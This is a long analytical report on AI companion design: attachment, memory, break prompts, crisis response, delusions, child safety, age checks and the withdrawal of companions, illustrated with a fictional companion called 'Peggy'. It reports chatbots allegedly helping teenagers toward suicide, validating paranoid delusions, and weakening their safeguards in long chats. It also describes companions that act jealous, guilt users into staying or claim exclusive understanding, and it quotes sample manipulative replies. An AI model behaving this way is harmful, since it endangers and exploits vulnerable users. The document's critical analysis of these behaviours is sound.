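Fiction is the exception. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and some adults choose such characters for the drama. A provider could let a character be jealous of a rival in the story but not of the user's real friends. This rule will sometimes be hard to apply, because users put real people into their stories.

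Knox and colleagues suggest two supportive replies: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back" and "It gives me calm to know that you're strengthening your other relationships." Either is much better than a jealous one, but the first makes a promise that the provider may break, and the second claims a feeling. If Joan tells Peggy that she will miss Thursday's call because Ruth has invited her to lunch, Peggy could say, "Lunch with Ruth sounds lovely. Shall I ring on Friday instead?" A bad reply would be "Oh. I did have Thursday planned for us. Didn't Ruth let you down last time?"

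A more ambitious rule would have the system encourage contact with other people even when the user hasn't mentioned it. Shi and colleagues propose that the system periodically prompt users to share a worry with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do something similar when a user seems to rely on it as a main source of emotional support. Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's own finding that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour.

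That figure describes what ChatGPT writes, and doesn't show whether users then contacted anyone. Contact would probably help, as it did for the students in the trial that UBC News reported, but the researchers had given those students someone to text. Zhao and colleagues got people to see more of each other by taking away their AI, a much stronger measure than a suggestion. No trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot's suggestion leads people to contact someone.

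A general prompt such as "Have you considered reaching out to a friend?" may well fail. It is useless to someone who has no friends, and it can sound like a brush-off to someone who has just admitted something painful. It could even be dangerous if the nearest person is a violent husband. A specific offer is more likely to work because it leaves less for the user to do. If Joan says that she misses her sister, Peggy could offer to help her write a text immediately. The company could test this by randomly assigning subscribers to receive general prompts, specific offers or neither, and asking them a week later whom they had contacted.

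### Memory across sessions

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. They argue that memory builds familiarity and so speeds up attachment. This is plausible, since people also grow closer through a shared past. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companions, also links attachment to memory and roleplay. But such accounts can't separate the effect of memory from everything else a companion does.

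Kirk's trial tested the effect of memory by assigning it at random, and found that it made little difference to most outcomes. Participants did notice when the model had memory, rating its memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to their earlier chats and 33.0 when it didn't. Memory moved them 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, but a warm model had much larger effects on both.

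Warm models even created an impression of memory. Among participants whose model had no access to earlier chats, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. A provider that limited memory but kept the model just as warm would therefore leave much of this impression intact.

The trial leaves the question open, partly because memory may matter more after a year than after four weeks. The reported averages also cover both people who discussed emotional subjects and people who debated policy, but the proposal applies only to emotional conversations. An effect confined to those conversations would look about half as large in the average. Still, the best available evidence gives little support for using a cap to prevent attachment.

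Memory also has benefits that a cap would remove. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot that combined memory with data from a wearable ring. Participants said memory made the chatbot more personal, and one person in the control group wished the chatbot could use past conversations to find patterns in their stress. In the group with memory and the ring, 14.8% doubted that the chatbot understood them, a smaller share than in the control group. The study can't show how much of this difference was due to memory rather than the ring, whose data were sometimes wrong. One participant complained that the chatbot said they had slept badly when they had slept well.

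Forgetting could be cruel in Morning Call's case. If Joan's husband dies in March and Peggy's memory of emotional conversations expires after two weeks, Peggy may ask Joan in April how he is.

Privacy is a better reason to limit memory. Nobody can steal, sell or subpoena a record that the provider hasn't kept. Deleting the provider's copy of a conversation also protects users who never become attached. Knox and colleagues add that the imbalance between a companion with perfect recall and a user who forgets could unsettle the relationship.

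Instead of a fixed cap, a provider could keep the few facts that prevent harm or that the user has asked it to keep, and delete the rest after a set time. Users should be able to see and correct what is stored about them. After Joan talks about the quarrel at her mother's funeral, Peggy could ask, "Would you like me to remember this for next time, or leave it here?" Peggy should never say, "I remember everything you've told me. Nobody else knows you like I do." A provider can forbid the system from using memory as a reason for the user to stay without making it forget anything.

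### Breaks, limits and notices

A provider can suggest a break during a long conversation or end it at a set limit. Both measures are meant to protect users' sleep and time with other people. A reasonable rule for adults is to suggest a break at a natural pause once a session has run long, let users set their own limits, and not lock anyone out by default.

There doesn't seem to be a published trial of break prompts or session limits in companion chat, so the evidence comes from other technology. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews research on phones and social media, where reminders, time limits and similar obstacles have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. An interruption that people welcome while scrolling through videos may hurt when they are telling a companion about their divorce.

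Chen and Gero also tested six ways of making a chatbot take more effort to use. One version hid each answer behind a cover that users could lift for only 15 seconds at a time. In writing tasks with 24 participants, all six versions increased people's sense that the work was their own, but also made the tasks take longer. Similar obstacles in a companion might lengthen the time people spend with it. Chen and Gero rejected long lockouts before the study because they seemed punitive in a chat made up of short turns.

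Voluntary limits will miss some of the people who need them. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025) reports a survey of 109 people in which 19.3% were unwilling to use any app that limits their phone use, because they didn't want restrictions or found such apps annoying. Users can get around compulsory limits by opening another chatbot when they reach the limit on one.

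It's also unclear how long a conversation is too long, because the trials so far provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. A provider might do better to have the companion respond to the user's circumstances than to set a fixed limit. At one in the morning, a companion could say, "It's late, and you said you're up at six. Shall we leave it there?" It shouldn't say, "Your session has ended. Come back tomorrow", when someone is halfway through explaining why she can't sleep.

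Shi and colleagues propose a different kind of interruption for general-purpose assistants. At sign-up, the provider would tell users that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may make them less inclined to seek it from people. Later, the system would notify them when a task had turned into emotional support. These notices address the problem that people drift into such conversations without choosing them. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional subjects were 4 points more comfortable disclosing personal information after a week than those who debated policy, and 9 points more comfortable after four weeks. Because the gap grew over time, a notice may work better early, if it works at all.

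Nobody has tested the notices either, and the system would first have to recognise the change. Imagine software that detects 90% of the roughly 3% of conversations that involve emotional support, and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 49:

share of notices that are correct = 27 ÷ (27 + 49) ≈ 36%

Nearly two in three notices would be mistaken, and people would soon learn to ignore them. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make about 74% of the notices correct, but the software would probably miss more of the conversations it should flag.

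The wording of a notice could also do harm. If a man asks for help with an email to his manager and mentions that his father is in intensive care, he shouldn't get "Notice: this conversation has moved from task support to emotional support." The notice has the same faults as a badly timed reminder, and may discourage him from mentioning his father again. A better reply would be "I'm sorry, that's a lot to carry at work. I can make the email short and ask for the week off. Is anyone going to the hospital with you?" This acknowledges the change of subject and brings up other people without a formal notice. A provider could compare the two replies in a trial by asking users a week later whether they had talked to anyone else about the problem.

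## Protecting children and people in crisis

The rules of conversation that suit most adults depend on users being able to judge what an AI system tells them, ask for what they need and stop when they want to, which some users can't do. A child may not have known enough people to find it strange when a chatbot acts devoted to them, and usually can't get professional help without an adult. A man who believes that a spirit speaks to him through ChatGPT may take sympathetic replies as confirmation. Discretion is usually welcome in conversation, but if a woman tells a chatbot that she is thinking of suicide, its discretion may keep people who could help her from finding out.

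### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the app's chatbots, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

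Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas, according to court papers quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* describes. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that she treated the app as a product at the pleading stage, when a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if true. The parties later settled, so no court tested Garcia's account against the evidence. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

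If Garcia's account is right, no safeguard kept a 14-year-old out of an intimate relationship with a chatbot, though one should have applied long before any crisis.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later began to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and had only sometimes offered crisis resources. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as being about self-harm. ChatGPT's mentions would include any reply urging him to ring a suicide helpline, so the 1,275 figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 377 messages are more important because they suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger. According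 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines alleged that OpenAI used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In the court filing that Carrier Management (2025) describes, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts went back years before he used it and that people had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Adam, for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

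Both sides' figures could be accurate. Software can flag hundreds of messages, and a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times, without anyone finding out. OpenAI introduced parental controls, with alerts to parents, only after the Raines sued.

ChatGPT's replies may also have become less safe as the conversations went on. In a post published the day the Raines sued, quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, OpenAI admitted that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might recommend a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, not Adam's conversations.

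In February 2026 a California judge placed the Raines' case under joint management with eleven others, over the Raines' objection (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths. In October 2026 eight US states filed their own suits against OpenAI, with many claims similar to those Meta had recently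 settled (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that his father believes ChatGPT persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. If these allegations are true, ChatGPT still had serious gaps in its safeguards eight months after the Raines sued.

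### Noticing the danger

A crisis procedure has to start with detection, and a single message is often not enough to identify a crisis. A question about who looks after a cat when its owner dies is ordinary by itself, but it suggests the user may be considering suicide if she wrote an hour earlier that she can't see a reason to go on.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two attempts to solve this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier warning signs in the same conversation. It also had a separate model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious concerns into later conversations for a limited time. Some researchers want a strict cap on memory between emotional conversations to protect against attachment. Such a cap would have to exempt these notes.

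In OpenAI's tests on long conversations, ChatGPT's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases "improved by 50%". When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave no starting figures, but simple arithmetic sets a limit on them. The share of safe responses can't exceed 100% after the update, so if the 50% is a relative increase:

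share of safe responses before the update ≤ 100% ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67%

ChatGPT must therefore have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. Afterwards it might have passed nearly all of them, or only 60% if it had passed 40% before. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ChatGPT probably does better in ordinary conversations. But publishing only the size of an improvement doesn't show that a system is safe.

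Independent evidence is older. In 2025, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that they answered inconsistently when questions about suicide were less extreme but could still lead to harm, according to Fortune (2025). All three have changed since then, so the study is more useful for deciding what kinds of questions to test than for judging how current models perform.

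### What should happen next

Once the system notices a risk, it should drop any fictional character, ask directly about suicide and refuse to give information that could help someone carry it out. Suppose Joan, the Morning Call subscriber, tells Peggy, "Don't ring on Thursday. I shan't be needing the calls any more." Peggy should ask, "Do you want to stop the service, or are you thinking of ending your life?" Asking doesn't seem to put the idea into people's heads, and the answer determines what Peggy should do next.

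When a suicidal person makes a dangerous request, an AI system should refuse it but keep talking. The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI could have blocked more than it did, but turning away a suicidal person can do harm that refusing a song lyric does not, because it may end the only conversation that person is having.

The next step is to connect the user with a person. ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, which suggests that the recommendations weren't working. When someone hasn't used a helpline number, the system should ask what stopped them and offer something different, such as texting. Peggy could offer to connect Joan to the Samaritans, a British helpline, and stay on the line until a volunteer answers.

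A provider can also contact somebody the user trusts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* sets out a procedure for adults:

1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case.
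4. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI notifies the contact.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* adds that the notification gives the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation, and that OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. Warning the user is respectful and may lead them to call the contact themselves, but it could also lead them to stop talking or switch to another app. Although an hour is quick for alerting a worried friend, it is slow in an emergency, and users with nobody to nominate get no protection from the feature. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published evidence on whether notified contacts get in touch or whether users are safer as a result.

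Human review at this scale is expensive, but a company as large as OpenAI could probably hire enough staff to do it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share held among the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, about 1.35 million people would show such signs each week. Spending five minutes on each would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff, not counting time spent on false alarms.

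Follow-up is the least developed part of the procedure. If Joan talks about suicide on Monday and Peggy asks on Tuesday only how she slept, Joan may conclude that nobody took her seriously. Peggy should say that it has been a hard couple of days and ask whether Joan spoke to anyone. A member of staff should ring as well, because a friendly call from software doesn't establish that Joan is safe. Providers could test follow-up by randomly varying the kind of check-in people get, as long as everyone in the trial gets the full emergency response.

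### Delusions

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. By August 2025 he had received many emails from users and relatives describing such cases. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata reported treating 12 patients that year, most of them young adults with underlying vulnerabilities, whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Other doctors described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis.

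In August 2025, a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths. One alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. In the other, the executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

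It is hard to tell from such cases how often chatbots cause delusions, if they do. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop one every year even if the chatbot had no effect on them, and many would have talked to it beforehand. The illness could also cause the heavy chatbot use, since someone in early mania may stop sleeping and type all night. People with psychosis have long built delusions around radios and televisions, so a delusion that involves a chatbot was not necessarily caused by one.

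Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to a paranoid belief by agreeing with it and supplying new reasons for it at any hour, which could plausibly turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief. Researchers could investigate this by comparing newly diagnosed patients' earlier chat logs with those of similar people who stayed well. They would need to look at what the chatbot wrote as well as how long people used it, because heavy use could be a symptom rather than a cause.

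A provider needn't wait for this research before acting, because agreeing that somebody's mother is a spy has no benefit that could justify the risk. If Joan says that her neighbour is sending her messages through the radiator, Peggy shouldn't agree or argue. It could say, "That sounds frightening. I don't think the radiator is sending messages, though. How much have you slept this week?" It should then encourage her to see a doctor, and treat any talk of confronting the neighbour as a sign that the neighbour may be in danger.

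### Three ways to protect children

Children face the same dangers as adults but have less experience to draw on, and they are still learning what friendship and romance are like. Nearly all the trials of warmth, farewells and memory used adults, so a provider can't assume a setting is safe for a 13-year-old just because adults coped with it.

The strictest option is a ban. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A ban is the surest way to keep a child out of a simulated love affair, provided the child can't get round it. But Adam Raine and Mathias Habib both used ChatGPT, and both began with schoolwork. A ban on companion apps wouldn't have affected either, and a ban on general-purpose assistants would take away a study tool that most teenagers use safely.

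A provider can instead remove the features most likely to create an unhealthy bond, such as romantic roleplay, claims of love, jealousy and encouragement to keep secrets. Children lose very little by this. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens does some of this by limiting how human the system can pretend to be. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, approve of a separate experience for minors but want evidence that the safeguards work. Providers could easily go too far, though. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a child sounds sad will avoid accusations of intimacy, but it will also miss the child who is about to mention being hit at home. The rule should therefore remove romantic features while still allowing the chatbot to respond with sympathy.

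Parental controls rely more on families. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and turn off voice or memory, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI also alerts them if it thinks the child may be in danger. In July 2026, the company extended these alerts to cases such as an account ban for violent activity, according to its German page on parental controls, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*. If it can't reach the parents of a child in danger, it may contact the police.

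Alerts could have addressed the gap in the Raine case by telling an adult what the software had found. But they work only if the accounts are linked, and the security company Bitdefender points out that teenagers can unlink theirs at any time. Parents also have to suspect a problem before they set anything up. Mathias Habib's father said his family had felt their son was "totally safe". Parental controls are therefore useful alongside safe defaults but are a poor replacement for them.

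### Finding out who is a child

All three options depend on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is an adult. The more reliable methods tend to place a greater burden on adults.

| Method | Accuracy | How a teenager might get round it | Privacy cost to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a date of birth | Depends on honesty | Give an earlier year | Very low |
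| Estimating age from use of the system | Uncertain, especially for new accounts | Open a new account or imitate an adult | The provider analyses everyone's behaviour |
| Estimating age from a selfie | Good for young children, poor near 18 | Ask an older friend to pose | Adults submit an image of their face |
| Checking an identity document | High if the document is the user's own | Borrow a parent's document | A legal name may become linked to intimate conversations |
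| Proof of age from an outside service | As good as that service's own check | Borrow an adult's phone | Low if the provider learns only "over 18" |

A rough calculation shows why selfies work badly near the threshold. Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. A 16-year-old then passes as an adult whenever it overestimates his age by at least two years:

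share of 16-year-olds who pass = 1 − Φ(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 25%

If the provider admits only people who look at least 21 to the software, about 5% of 16-year-olds pass, assuming the software's errors are normally distributed. But the software also turns away about 63% of 20-year-olds and 9% of 25-year-olds, who then have to show a document or accept a children's version. Adults who look young, or who have no passport or driving licence, are affected most.

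ChatGPT switches to its teen mode automatically when OpenAI knows or suspects that the user is a teenager. Fewer adults then have to prove their age, but OpenAI has to infer everyone's age from some kind of information about them. TechRepublic reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account, and found that age assurance had weaknesses and the controls took effect late. These results don't show how well the current version works.

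Providers can limit the damage from errors in age checks by relying less on age. If the crisis procedure is the same for everyone, a 16-year-old who passes as 19 still gets help. A provider could also require document checks only for romantic roleplay and leave ordinary conversation open to all. When it needs proof of age, an outside service should check the document and then delete the image. The reported bid for Character.AI's chat histories is a good reason for both precautions.

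### Young people with nowhere else to go

Restrictions also harm some children. A gay 15-year-old, for example, might have parents who would throw him out if they knew. He can't see a therapist without their permission, and he doesn't trust his school. He talks to a chatbot at night, and it tells him there is nothing wrong with him. A ban would end those conversations, and an alert that he was in distress might start the conversation with his parents that he fears. He could then move to an app with no safeguards.

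About one in eight American teenagers has gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot. We don't know how many of them would otherwise have talked to a person and how many to nobody, so we also don't know how many would be harmed by losing access. According to OpenAI's filing, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help. If that is right, he had already tried the advice to "talk to someone you trust."

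This is a strong argument against a general ban and against letting parents read everything. It does little to justify romantic roleplay or a chatbot that presents itself as the only one who understands, because a frightened teenager can get kindness and accurate information without either. Parental alerts are the hardest case because a parent may be the danger. A provider could let teenagers nominate a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and have its reviewers contact that person first when the conversation suggests this. Reviewers will sometimes judge this wrongly. If a teenager's life is in immediate danger and the second adult doesn't answer, the reviewers should call the emergency services.

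## Planning for updates, withdrawal and endings

Safeguards can hurt people too. Several users described Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s as "absolute hell" (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *"Death" of a Chatbot*). Users can also grieve when a provider changes a companion to save money or improve the product, or when it goes out of business. But when a companion never ends, some users come to feel that they aren't allowed to leave it.

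### Four withdrawals

Replika used to let paying subscribers have erotic roleplay with their companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

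*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 in total (0.13% of posts) before the removal to 63 (0.65%) after it. The mood of the posts did not worsen in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update that June, so the removal was probably responsible. The posts don't show how common the distress was among Replika's users, most of whom never post on Reddit, but some of it was serious enough for moderators to post links to suicide hotlines.

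The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies communication at Syracuse University, questioned 58 users in the days before and after. Many described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion on another app. One man told Banks he felt he was "losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025). The users knew that their companions weren't people. Their reactions varied, and Syracuse University notes that a few were merely disappointed. Banks worries that the others may grieve without support, because few people recognise losing a chatbot as a real loss.

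GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but its withdrawal caused the largest protest. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people objected under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. In January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February, giving users two weeks to prepare. The Guardian reported that some people with GPT-4o partners saw the date, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke.

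The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* says that users in the #Keep4o campaign mourned GPT-4o as they would a dead friend. But in the study behind the article, Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), only about 27% of the 1,482 posts expressed attachment to the model. About 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for instance because people had built their work around it. Some posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,000 posts from the campaign and found that people wrote about OpenAI's conduct as often as about their own experiences with the model. OpenAI might therefore have prevented some of the anger, though not the grief, by treating users better.

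The most recent case comes from China, where rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion feature that day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting the characters on 15 October. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a student who tried to rebuild her character on other platforms and was disappointed every time. Another user gave up on Maoxiang because it showed ads and her characters kept slipping out of role. A third had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her ex-boyfriend. She said the chats had become an addiction that tied her to the past, but she would still pay to have them back.

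The two apps could have provided a useful comparison of sudden and gradual withdrawal, but Sixth Tone interviewed Doubao users, and nobody seems to have studied how Qwen's users fared.

### Why a small change can feel like a loss

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues think people mourn when they stop seeing the companion as the same individual. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version the companion stayed the same, and in the other it turned cold and rejected them. Some participants also read that they could go back to the original. The table gives their average mourning scores out of 100.

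| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but people still mourned it far more than one that hadn't changed. It also made people slightly uneasy about an update that had changed nothing, perhaps because they wondered what the company was hiding.

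Improvements can also cause mourning. In a further experiment with 302 users, the mourning score was 13.9 for no change and 21.4 for a companion that understood language better. It rose to 40.0 for a more capable companion that could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Users only imagined these updates, so the scores show how they expect to feel. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that a change feels like a loss when it disrupts several of the features a user recognises the companion by. A provider therefore can't predict users' reactions from how much of the software it has changed.

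*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence and covers 30 cases. The provider gave inadequate notice in 20 of them and no practical help with the transition in 22. For 19 cases, the researchers also used software to classify about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the two weeks after it. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% when the change took effect. If 1% of posts contained such language beforehand, about 1.11% would afterwards.

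The jump in those odds was about 1.46 times as large when the provider had removed something the relationship depended on. When users got no practical help, the jump in expressions of loneliness was about 1.49 times as large. Inadequate notice did not predict a worse immediate reaction, but signs of depression grew faster over the following days.

These estimates are rough. The average rise in suicidal language could be due to chance, and the software may have misread some posts about a companion's "death". Do and colleagues also left out most changes that provoked no complaints, which would make disruptions look worse than they usually are. The case for giving notice rests more on an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues describe. People felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the warning helped strongly attached people most.

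### Bonds with no natural end

Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or has a baby, usually without anyone having to announce that they're over. Knox and colleagues list the absence of natural endpoints among the harmful traits of AI companions. An AI companion can stay available and act as keen as ever for decades, so the user has to decide to end the relationship. They also list vulnerability to "product sunsetting", meaning the company may withdraw the product. A companion can have both traits, so a user may feel bound to it for years and then lose it in a week.

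Guilt about leaving a companion can be intense. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that his companion's existence depended on his account. He worried about what would happen to her if he could no longer talk to her, and for the next day he couldn't face her. Others have described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Some companions make this worse by saying that they are hurt or afraid. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that Replika sent her an "I miss you" message two minutes after she downloaded it. These anecdotes don't show how many people feel guilty, but the remedy is simple. If Joan tells Peggy that she feels bad about stopping her Morning Call subscription, Peggy can say, "You can stop whenever you like, and you don't owe me anything. Shall I cancel from Monday?"

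A provider could go further and build in an ending. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children who kept them, but some that were well looked after found a partner and left home. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could gradually need the user less, or reach the end of its story. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed a cloud-shaped companion that suggests finishing once the user has made progress with other people, for example by contacting a friend.

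Nobody has tested whether such endings help. They seem suitable when a companion is teaching a shy student to make conversation, but cruel when the user is a housebound woman with nobody else to call. For most adults, a provider should make leaving easy but not require it.

Some evidence suggests that people cope better when they choose to end the relationship themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships and found that people who had made this choice seemed readier to move on. But such posts were uncommon, and the paper also lists getting stuck trying to fix the companion as a response pattern among these users. People who choose to leave may also have already been less attached or more ready to stop.

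### A procedure for the provider

Under a proposal by Do and colleagues, a provider would ask before making a change whether it removes something the relationship depends on, whether it affects vulnerable people, whether users will know what is happening and when, and what practical help they will get. The provider can answer all four questions before the change upsets anyone.

The first task is to find out whether an update alters the persona. If Morning Call wants to replace the model behind Peggy, it could test both versions on the same conversations, including a bereavement, a disagreement and an old joke. It should also ask some long-standing subscribers to try both without knowing which is which, because they may notice changes that scores alone miss. Many #Keep4o users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", yet *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations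 of GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy.

If the persona does change, the company should tell users in advance what will change, on what date, and whether the change is permanent. Vagueness about permanence can do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One person kept loading archived conversations into new systems and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". This is in tension with the finding that an option to go back reduces mourning. The best compromise is probably to offer the old version for a fixed period and then withdraw it on the announced date. There's no good evidence on how long the notice should be.

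Practical help can include refunds, a transfer to another service, or a readable export of conversations. Inflection gave users of its chatbot Pi an export tool when it moved into business products. After a funding round collapsed, Embodied, which made a robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, introduced a way to keep the robot's basic functions working. An export preserves the record of a relationship, but the Chinese cases suggest that it may not preserve what users valued. Providing an export also takes money, which a failing company is short of. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep services running or a contractual duty to release the code. Morning Call could set aside three months' running costs before it launches.

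Some users will need a person to talk to. In *Artificial Intelligence DIsContinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) compare the sudden loss of a mental health chatbot to a therapist ending treatment badly. The provider of such a chatbot should hand users over to a clinician before closing the service. Morning Call has no clinicians, but its staff could ring the subscribers who talk to Peggy most and ask who else they have to talk to.

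Finally, the provider must keep the power to act immediately when a model is dangerous. It should tell users this when they sign up, so that a promise of advance notice doesn't stop it from protecting them.

### What Lange's principles add

Lange argues that providers wrong users by encouraging expectations while keeping the power to overturn them at will, and proposes three design principles. The principles overlap with this procedure, but they also limit the reasons for which a provider may change a companion.

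| Lange's principle | What it requires | Harm it reduces | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment calibration | No promises in the companion's voice that the company won't stand behind | Betrayal when "I'll always be here" proves false | Warmth and memory may still suggest permanence |
| Separation of commercial interests from control | Independent review of updates, compulsory notice, limits on making money from confidences | Changes that serve revenue at users' expense | The company still controls the companion |
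| Continuity assurance | Help with transitions, portable records, time to opt out of a new personality | Sudden loss, and loss of shared history | Grief, if the replacement feels like someone else |

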